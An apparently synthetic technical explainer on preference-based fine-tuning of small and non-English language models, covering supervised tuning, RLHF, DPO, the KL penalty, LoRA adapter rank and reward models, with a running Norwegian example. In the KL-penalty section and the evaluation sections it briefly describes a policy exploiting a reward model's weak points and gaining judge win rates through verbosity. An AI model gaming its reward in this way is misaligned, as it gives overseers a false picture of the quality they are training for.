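# Preference-based fine-tuning of small and non-English language models: benefits and costs

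## What preference-based fine-tuning is

Preference-based fine-tuning adapts a language model by training it on comparisons between answers. Each comparison pairs a better and a worse answer to the same request, and training shifts the model towards answers like the better one. Developers normally do this late, after training the model first on a very large body of ordinary text and then on example answers to copy. People who adapt small or non-English models often stop after the example answers, because comparisons cost money and hardly exist in most languages.

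### Learning from text and from example answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token of web pages, books and other text well. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, write that predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

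Supervised tuning (SFT) deals with the mismatch by example. Developers collect prompts together with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training maximises

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability that the model $\pi_\theta$ gives to each token of the example, with the prompt and the earlier tokens before it. On small models people often train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. A little data goes a long way towards teaching the form of a conversation. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, built a Norwegian chat model and taught it to respond to prompts with a single pass over 1,000 English examples.

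In the formula, every token of the example counts the same, and no token counts as bad. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) rewrites supervised tuning as a form of reinforcement learning in which each token earns a constant score of 1. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and ran into the consequence. The objective treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms alike, and it pushes the model to imitate all the human examples, including the poor ones.

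According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a search agent, imitation can't teach a model what people can judge but not demonstrate, so the demonstrator's skill limits the model's. This is a rule of thumb, since a model trained on many people's answers can avoid errors that only a few of them make. Training on comparisons does seem to raise the limit. In the Reddit experiment, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

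### One preference pair, in Norwegian

Suppose a user asks in Norwegian for a friendly way to end a message to a friend. One possible answer is "sees neste gang" ("see you next time"), which is what a Norwegian would write. Another is "jeg vil se deg neste gang" (literally "I will see you next time"), which any Norwegian would understand but would also notice follows English wording. Samuel and colleagues used both phrasings in their guidelines for native-speaking raters to illustrate translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text.

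The prompt and the two answers make a preference pair. "Sees neste gang" is the chosen answer and "jeg vil se deg neste gang" is the rejected one. Supervised tuning could use only the chosen answer. The pair also shows that the rejected answer, which the model might well produce, is worse.

The preference label does not record why the line was chosen. The chosen line is both more idiomatic and half as long, so a model trained on many such pairs could learn to write good Norwegian or just to be brief. Separating the two effects requires a dataset in which idiom and length vary independently. This ambiguity causes much of the trouble with preference data and with measuring its effects.

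The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. Suppose that after supervised tuning it gives "sees neste gang" a probability of 10% and "jeg vil se deg neste gang" 30%. (Whole answers of realistic length have far smaller probabilities, but the reasoning is the same.) The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy made at that point. Preference tuning should reverse the order of the two probabilities in the policy, while the reference model keeps the old values for comparison.

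### Full RLHF and two shorter routes

The classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (full RLHF), has three stages. Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised tuning on about 13,000 prompts, using answers that a team of 40 contractors helped to write. The contractors then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. A reward model trained on good Norwegian comparisons might give "sees neste gang" 2.0 and the alternative 0.5. In the last stage, the policy produced answers to 31,000 further prompts without human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), made high-scoring answers more likely.

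Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This result did much to make the method famous, but it reflects the combined effect of supervised and preference tuning, because GPT-3 had received neither.

The last stage is computationally demanding. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) count at least four models in it: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. Small teams have therefore looked for less demanding alternatives.

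Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that DPO combines reward modelling and reinforcement learning into one loss that resembles supervised training. Training uses both Norwegian lines and widens the gap between their log-probabilities relative to the reference model. It does not require generating or scoring new answers.

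Developers who keep the scoring step can still avoid training their own reward model. They can use a published one, or prompt a general language model to grade answers, in which case it is called a judge. Samuel and colleagues assumed that a lower-resource language has no preference data for training a reward model, so they had an existing multilingual model, Mistral Nemo 12B, score each Norwegian answer out of ten.

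Both routes still need supervised tuning first, and small models need it most. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) found that preference tuning applied directly to small base models brought little or no improvement on any task. Using 10% of the training data for supervised tuning first was enough to fix this.

### The KL penalty, and whose answers the model learns from

A policy that chases a score without restraint will find the score's weak points. If most of the chosen answers in the training pairs were short, the reward model may give top marks to a bare "sees", or to something shorter and sillier. The usual protection is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

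$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,k(x,y), \qquad k(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ the price of moving. Averaged over the policy's own answers, $k$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If training has raised "sees neste gang" from 10% to 60%, $k$ is the logarithm of 6, or about 1.8, and at $\beta = 1$ a score of 2.0 shrinks to 0.2. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores mean something. It also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single stock answer.

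The choice of $\beta$ can greatly change the result. Lambert derives the best possible policy under this objective, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. In the Norwegian example, the idiomatic line starts out a third as likely as the other, and its score is 1.5 higher. At $\beta = 1$, it ends up about 1.5 times as likely as the other line. At $\beta = 0.1$, it ends up about a million times as likely. The same preference data can therefore shift the model slightly or almost eliminate the less idiomatic line. Because the effect also depends on the scale of the scores, a value of $\beta$ from one project is a poor guide to the right value for another.

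It also matters who wrote the answers. Data are on-policy if the model being trained produced them, and off-policy if they came from another source, such as a person, a stronger model or a translation system. If the model wrote both Norwegian lines, the pair corrects a mistake the model actually makes, but if a translation system wrote the rejected line, the pair may train the model to avoid something it would never have said. Supervised tuning is usually off-policy because the answers come from another source. Reinforcement learning is on-policy or close to it. The Norwegian model, for example, learned from answers that a copy of itself, at most three updates old, had just produced. DPO can use pairs of either kind.

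### Small models and thinly supplied languages

"Small" has no fixed definition, but models of up to about 14 billion parameters are still called small, and most of the evidence on tuning them comes from models with 0.1 to 9 billion. Small models are appealing because users can run them on their own hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a single good consumer graphics card. The owner pays no fee per request, and a clinic or law firm can keep confidential text in the building.

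For languages other than English and Chinese, a lack of data limits fine-tuning more than a lack of hardware. Samuel and colleagues write that lower-resource languages have neither instruction datasets written by native speakers nor fluent chat models that could generate substitutes. Preference comparisons by native speakers are scarcer still. Even Norwegian, which is comparatively well resourced, with about five million speakers and several pretrained models of its own, had no manually written set of example answers.

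The common substitute is machine translation from English, but *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites findings that models tuned on translated instructions develop weaker preferences for natural, idiomatic language. Small models may already prefer translationese. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026), the smaller multilingual models consistently favoured it over Swedish writers' wording, often even when they could not see the English source. A Norwegian policy that starts at 10 against 30 is therefore plausible.

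### How researchers measure a gain

The most common measure is the win rate. Two models answer the same prompts, a person or an automated judge picks the better answer to each, and a tie counts as half a win. A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 60%. Readers need to know which model it was compared with, because beating a strong commercial model means something different from beating the model's own supervised version.

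A fixed benchmark measures a model's accuracy on questions with known answers, without comparing it to another model. The Norwegian reading-comprehension test NorQuAD is an example. Such benchmarks suit knowledge and comprehension but not style, since both Norwegian lines would pass a test of whether the model knows how to say goodbye.

Asking a group of native speakers is the best way to measure fluency, but it is slow. Samuel and colleagues hired five, who each spent 15 to 20 hours comparing 300 pairs of answers from three models. Excluding ties, individual raters agreed with the consensus 83.2% of the time, so even native speakers differ noticeably about what sounds natural.

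Most studies use a language-model judge instead. In AlpacaEval, a widely used English test, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline. Its great weakness was length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked one and the same model to be concise and then to be detailed, and its win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is to fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

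$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate if both answers were equally long. The same model's range then narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%, and the ranking of models came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where human users vote (the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98).

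The length correction matters for preference tuning because the models that fell furthest in the ranking were open ones that had gone through RLHF, which suggests that part of their apparent progress was verbosity. Human raters also favor longer answers, though less strongly. In the Reddit experiment, controlling for length reduced the preference for the trained models' summaries by about five percentage points, and the larger model still won about 65% of the time. The correction doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length.

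LLM judges also show position bias, a tendency to pick an answer for its place in the prompt. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare summaries in both orders, with no option of a tie, and swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. A simple defence is to ask in both orders and discard contradictory verdicts. Judges also tend to favour their own output. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), this bias can extend to whole model families, and judges now help to train reward models as well as to evaluate. If the judge that scored a model in training, or a close relative of that judge, also grades the finished model, some of the measured gain may only reflect that the model has learned the judge's preferences.

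In English, strong LLM judges agree with people more than 80% of the time. There is much less evidence for other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges in the main archive of language-processing papers, but only 33 used them to evaluate in multilingual or low-resource settings, typically with a single judge. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges on five tasks in 25 languages. Consistency of verdicts across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it was worst in low-resource languages. Neither a larger judge nor multilingual training reliably helped.

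LLM judges can favour text that reads like a translation, which matters for the Norwegian pair. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o human-written passages in 30 languages alongside versions machine-translated into another language and back. They counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the passages were swapped. The judge showed little bias towards the machine-translated version in high-resource languages, but much more in low-resource ones. A judge with this bias would prefer "jeg vil se deg neste gang", and a model trained on its preferences could have a rising win rate while native readers liked its output less.

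A developer with a small model and a language other than English therefore faces three questions. How much does training on preference comparisons after supervised fine-tuning improve answers, once we control for answer length and the judge's own preferences? How much do the computing and data cost compared with full RLHF? In which languages do the gains hold when the comparisons or the scorer come from another language?

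## Low-rank adapters and how much they can learn

Developers must first choose which weights to train. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. ("Full" has a different meaning in "full RLHF", which refers to a training procedure. PPO and DPO can each train either the whole model or an adapter.) People with a single graphics card usually train an adapter by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), mainly to save memory. An adapter has far fewer trainable weights, so it may not be able to learn everything in the data. Whether it can depends on how much information preference training supplies.

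### What an adapter adds to a weight matrix

A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, then $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The developer chooses the rank $r$, usually between 1 and 256, and the constant $\alpha$, often 32, which scales the correction.

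A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 weights each, so the adapter has 131,072 trainable weights, or 0.8% as many as the full matrix. The product $BA$ is also 4,096 by 4,096 and can alter every entry of $W$. But it can shift the layer's output in only 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning can shift it in all 4,096.

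$A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. In preference tuning, the policy therefore starts identical to the reference model.

QLoRA saves more memory by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each and training ordinary adapters on top. *SHARD* (2026) used it for models of 24 and 27 billion parameters, with slightly lower training fidelity as the tradeoff. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that saving memory is separate from preference training. A developer can run DPO with QLoRA, with plain LoRA or on all the weights.

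### The capacity argument

The best-known case for small adapters is Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret*. It argues in three steps that reinforcement learning needs very little capacity.

The first premise is that each scored answer supplies about one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The model wrote the text itself, so only the score is news. More formally, methods such as PPO update the model by $G = S \cdot \text{Adv}$. Here $S$ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and the advantage $\text{Adv}$ is how far the answer's reward lies above or below what was expected. Anyone could compute $S$ without knowing what the reward function favours. What the update reveals about the reward function $R$ therefore can't exceed the information in the advantage:

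$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv}) \lesssim \log_2 B,$$

where $B$ is the number of levels the advantage can take. With two levels, the limit is one bit.

The second premise concerns the size of a training run. One of the company's runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, that is at most about 320,000 bits of information.

The third premise concerns how much information an adapter can store. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, and earlier research estimated that neural networks can store about 2 bits per weight. The adapter could therefore store about 6 million bits, nearly twenty times as much as the training run could supply.

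Supervised tuning needs far more capacity, because the model has to reproduce somebody else's text, at roughly one bit per token, so 10,000 example answers of 300 tokens contain 3 million bits. This overstates the capacity needed, since a model can learn from examples without memorising them.

The argument shows only that the adapter has enough capacity. Thinking Machines Lab ran experiments to find out whether the adapter learns the right thing in training, and whether it does so quickly.

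### Rank, learning rate, batch size and layers

The company tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every condition. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, rank-1 adapters on Llama 3.1 8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, reports matching reward curves for rank 1 and full fine-tuning on the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3.

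Rank did matter in supervised tuning. High-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did too at first, but then improved more slowly, and this slowdown began earlier at lower ranks.

The best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. For runs of under about 100 steps, the factor may be nearer 15, because $B$ has to grow from zero before changes to $A$ have much effect. Thinking Machines Lab has no adequate theory for the factor of ten. Rank had little effect on the best rate, which changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. The division by $r$ helps to explain this, since it makes the correction an average of $r$ terms that start with the same expected size.

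Published learning rates vary widely. For DPO with rank 16 and $\alpha$ = 32, *SHARD* used a learning rate of 0.0000005, while *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) used one a hundred times higher. A developer who tries only one rate could easily blame the adapter for poor results that the learning rate caused.

In some supervised runs, large batches hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and raising the adapters' rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches. Hugging Face advises using fewer than 32 examples per step.

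The choice of layers made a bigger difference. Many early users adapted only the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens. Thinking Machines Lab got better results by adapting the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's weights. Adapters of rank 128 on the feed-forward matrices did better than adapters of rank 256 on the attention matrices, although both had about 250 million trainable weights. The simple advice is to adapt every matrix.

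### How small is too small

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took the idea to an extreme by training only a handful of numbers and using fixed matrices to spread their effect over the whole model. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. On one of the tests, supervised tuning with 13 numbers scored 83%, while reinforcement learning scored 91%. This difference fits the capacity argument, though Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would have left less to learn.

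Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance, so tiny adapters may work less well for small models. Other work on small models is also less encouraging. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 12 kinds of adapter on maths. A 1.5-billion-parameter model started at an average of 40.5% and reached 42.5% with a rank-32 adapter and 44.9% with full fine-tuning. Rank 1 and other drastic reductions limited learning. But the main comparison used the same learning rate for every method, which by the tenfold rule would put the adapters at a disadvantage.

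In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for at most 24 hours on one graphics card. The models learned little at rank 8. At rank 256, some improved considerably, and one that had already had reinforcement learning went from 28.9% to 40.0% on a competition test. But a model specialised in maths and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost accuracy during training at the same rank. Rank 1 is therefore a poor default for models below about 2 billion parameters, and a very high rank is also risky.

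### From maths answers to human preferences

All the reinforcement-learning runs above used maths problems whose answers a program can check. None used human preferences, so it is unclear whether the first premise holds for preference-based fine-tuning.

This largely holds for reinforcement learning against a reward model or a judge. A judge that picks one of ten marks supplies at most 3.3 bits per answer, so the 320,000 answers in the earlier example would carry at most about 1.1 million bits, well under the 3 million weights of a rank-1 adapter. A reward model's scores are finer, but each extra bit requires twice as many distinguishable levels, so the total grows slowly as the scores become finer.

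DPO is harder to judge. The label on a preference pair is one bit, and if the policy wrote both answers, the argument holds much as before. If somebody else wrote them, the wording is informative too. If the policy gives "sees neste gang" a probability of 10%, seeing that phrase carries 3.3 bits, while an idiom the policy would write once in a million attempts carries about 20. Those 20 bits only reflect random sampling if the policy produced the idiom, but they are evidence about Norwegian if a native speaker wrote it, and DPO makes the phrase more likely relative to the rejected one. Off-policy DPO therefore lies somewhere between reinforcement learning and supervised tuning in how much an adapter has to learn.

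*SHARD* trained on 6,000 preference pairs. If each of the two answers in a pair had 200 tokens and every token carried one bit, which is a generous estimate, the pairs would contain 2.4 million bits. A rank-16 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 44 million weights and could store about 88 million bits at 2 bits per weight, so the data would fit easily. With 300,000 pairs, the same calculation gives 120 million bits, which is more than the adapter could store, and a higher rank would be worth trying.

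A few experiments have tested adapters on preference data directly. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work on LLaMA-7B in which RLHF with adapters and PPO matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning beat LoRA in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), which used a much smaller model, on the scale of GPT-2. Adapters also don't prevent a model from learning annotators' biases, such as a preference for long answers. In *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), models trained with DPO picked up such biases both at 0.5 billion parameters with full fine-tuning and at 8 billion with adapters.

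*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs* is older and uses models that few people would now choose, but its design is still useful. It covers more than 300 runs on four 7-billion-parameter models, with two preference datasets, supervised tuning or DPO, and LoRA or QLoRA. The best rank on validation data was 64 for supervised tuning and 16 for DPO. This supports the capacity argument only weakly, because the search covered ranks 32 to 128 for supervised tuning and 8 to 32 for DPO. LoRA and QLoRA performed similarly.

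In those runs, the better training method depended on the starting model. After training on answers chosen for helpfulness, Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AlpacaEval win rate of 15.3% with DPO and 8.1% with supervised tuning, while the base model had 3.6% with DPO and 7.1% with supervised tuning. Preference pairs whose safe answers were also informative generally gave better results than pairs whose safe answers were often refusals.

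### Rank collapse

Raising the rank increases an adapter's capacity, but it can do more harm than wasting memory. In one case, reported in *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026), a higher rank ruined the model. Kazakov and Javat trained the base version of Qwen3 8B on hard maths problems with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO, and changed only the rank between runs. GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so it needs no critic.

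| Rank | Trained weights | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 1.0 | 79.3% |
| 8 | 22 million | 4.7 | 78.1% |
| 16 | 44 million | 7.1 | 76.2% |
| 64 | 174 million | 13.8 | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 9.7 | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 18.0 | 2.3% |

Accuracy fell from 73.1% at rank 64 to 4.7% at rank 128, a drop Kazakov and Javat call rank collapse. Doubling the batch size from 64 to 128 answers cut accuracy at rank 64 to 8.7%, and a second random seed gave almost the same figure. Having the model write 16 answers per prompt instead of 8 raised accuracy at rank 256 only to 6.6%.

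The effective rank in the table measures how many directions the finished update uses, giving weaker directions less weight. At rank 256 it was 18, or 7% of what was available. But the failed adapter at rank 256 had a higher effective rank than the working one at rank 64, so low effective rank alone can't explain the failure.

The lowest-rank results in the table support the capacity argument. Rank 1 scored as well as any other rank and slightly better than full fine-tuning with the same seed (77.3%). That difference means little because full fine-tuning scores ranged from 64% to 78% across three seeds, but there is no sign that rank 1 had too little capacity.

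It is unclear why the high ranks failed. Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, but it tuned the learning rate for each condition, whereas Kazakov and Javat kept one rate and made a single pass over 5,399 problems. In the large-batch runs, the high-rank adapters stayed near zero throughout, so they may never have begun to learn. Dividing by $r$ may have made the updates too small at high rank. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this problem and the remedy of dividing by $\sqrt{r}$ instead. However, Thinking Machines Lab found nearly identical early learning curves at all ranks when dividing by $r$. Repeating the high-rank runs at several learning rates would help to explain the failure.

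Kazakov and Javat suggest other kinds of adapter as a safer choice, including DoRA, which treats the size and direction of each column of weights separately. However, they tested DoRA only up to rank 64, where plain LoRA still worked at the same batch size. DoRA also came out ahead in the comparison by Yin and colleagues, with 46.6%. In supervised tuning, *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that such advantages nearly vanish once each method has its own learning rate, with differences of at most about two percentage points between plain LoRA and its variants on a 1-billion-parameter model.

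Kazakov and Javat started from a base model, and supervised tuning beforehand might change the rank at which training fails. But earlier training doesn't reliably prevent the failure. Khan and colleagues used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 that had already been trained extensively for maths, and it also came close to collapse at high ranks. Both studies rewarded correct maths answers, so they don't show whether preference data would cause the same problem. A developer can easily avoid the risk by starting at a low rank.

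### Rank and drift from the reference model

A low rank also seems to keep the policy close to the reference model, which is the job of the KL penalty. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derived an upper limit on the KL divergence for a simplified network with a single layer. Leaving out small terms, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \mu e^{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{rk}\,\big(\lVert B_0\rVert\,\lVert\Delta A\rVert + \lVert A_0\rVert\,\lVert\Delta B\rVert\big),$$

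where $k$ is the width of the input, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting matrices, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the changes that training makes to them. The limit rises with the rank $r$. A rising limit doesn't prove that the actual drift rises, and the derivation assumes that $B$ starts with random values, when in practice it starts at zero. Its authors offer it as intuition only.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on school maths for 300 steps of GRPO, at ranks from 4 to 128, with and without the KL penalty. Drift increased with rank, and models trained at ranks of 64 and above drifted about ten times as far as those at ranks of 16 and below. Removing the penalty barely changed average accuracy on the training task and saved some time. The contrast was sharpest for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma. With full fine-tuning,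 its reward fell to zero without the penalty and stayed at 3.0 with it, while with a rank-16 adapter its reward was just under 4.0 either way.

This result comes from one random seed and one set of hyperparameters. A learning rate that suits an adapter is probably about ten times too high for full fine-tuning, so the rate may account for part of the collapse. But Khan and colleagues saw a similar relation between rank and drift. In Llama 3.2 1B, training reduced the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely it spreads probability across possible next tokens, by 14% at rank 8 and 93% at rank 256.

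Preference tuning with adapters may still need the penalty, which exists largely because a reward model can give a bad answer a high score. A maths checker avoids this problem because it gives no credit for a wrong answer, however far the policy drifts. However, Rottman and colleagues mention an earlier study with PPO and Llama in which adapters achieved a high win rate without the penalty, so a developer who uses a low rank could reasonably try a weaker penalty and read the resulting answers.

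### When an adapter is enough

An adapter should be enough for a model that has already had supervised tuning and is now being trained on a few thousand preference pairs. Rank 16 or 32 on every weight matrix is a sensible start, with a search over learning rates around ten times the usual value for full fine-tuning. The case for an adapter is strongest for models of about 7 billion parameters and for answers that the model wrote itself. Below 2 billion parameters, it is worth comparing two or three ranks and, where memory allows, full fine-tuning.

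Adapters are more likely to fall short when the model has to learn from a lot of new text. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises experiments on Llama-2-7B in which adapters of ranks 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning in instruction tuning and in continued pretraining, where a model keeps learning from ordinary text. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning only in instruction tuning. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

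This matters for languages that barely appear in the base model's training data. Preferring "sees neste gang" to a clumsier phrase is a small adjustment for a model that already produces both. A model trained on little Norwegian must first learn the vocabulary and grammar, which is much closer to continued pretraining. It probably needs full fine-tuning on Norwegian text, or at least a high-rank adapter, before preference pairs are worth collecting.

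## Reward models and their uses in tuning a small model

During training, a policy generates new answers that no set of preference pairs will cover. A reward model trained on the pairs can score those answers.

### From preference pairs to a score

The last layer of a language model turns an internal vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, a developer replaces this layer with a much smaller one that produces a single number. The model reads the prompt and a complete answer, and the number at the final token is the score. As Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write it,

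$$r_\phi(x,y) = h_{[x,y]} W_r,$$

where $h_{[x,y]}$ is the vector at the final token and $W_r$ is the new layer. Training usually adjusts the rest of the network too, either directly or through an adapter.

The usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It takes the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one to be $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

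$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose that partway through training "sees neste gang" scores 1.2 and "jeg vil se deg neste gang" scores 0.2. The gap is 1, so the probability is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693, and swapping the two scores would raise the loss to 1.313. Training pushes the scores apart in proportion to one minus the probability, which is 0.269 here and would be only 0.047 at a gap of 3. The push is therefore strongest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, including any that the annotator mislabelled. Mislabelled pairs are common because preference labels are judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that annotators may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

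The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss of 0.313. Adding a constant to both scores changes nothing, and that constant can differ between prompts. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) concludes that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. A developer can compare two answers to one question, but can't infer that an answer scoring 2 on one question is better than an answer scoring 1 on another. Reinforcement learning can cope with these shifts because it compares each answer's score with the expected score for the same prompt. Santacroce and colleagues note that developers still often rescale the scores to average zero over the supervised model's answers, which makes PPO more stable.

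The score also doesn't show which qualities of an answer produced it. In an example from Huo and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer about mitochondria and −0.92 to a long-winded, wrong one. The gap could be due to either correctness or length.

### Four uses of a reward model

The simplest use is best-of-n sampling. The model writes several answers to a user's request, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the top score. This needs no training, so a developer can try it first, but the model must generate n answers to every request instead of one. The reward model only has to find the best of a few answers from the same source, and benchmarks predict this ability well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model.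 The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the chosen answers' results on seven ordinary tests.

Filtering makes the same selection before training. The reward model picks the best answer to each prompt, and the developer uses these answers for supervised tuning so that the finished model gives better answers at the first attempt. Keeping every answer above a fixed score would be a mistake, because the same score can mean different things for different prompts. Filtering also discards the losing answers.

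DPO needs a rejected answer as well as a chosen one. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had small multilingual models write 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts per language, and scored every answer with an open reward model. The top-scoring answer became the chosen one. For the rejected one, they took the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, because earlier work in English had found this better than taking the lowest-scoring one. If the scores are roughly normal, more than four standard deviations separate the two answers, so the reward model can make sizeable errors without reversing their order.

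The most demanding use of a reward model is scoring answers during reinforcement learning. It gives feedback on answers that nobody could have collected beforehand, but it has to judge text increasingly unlike its own training data.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it works for this last use. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 different reward models, using a method related to GRPO. They used a separate reward model as a proxy for the true preferences. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the true improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore harmless errors.

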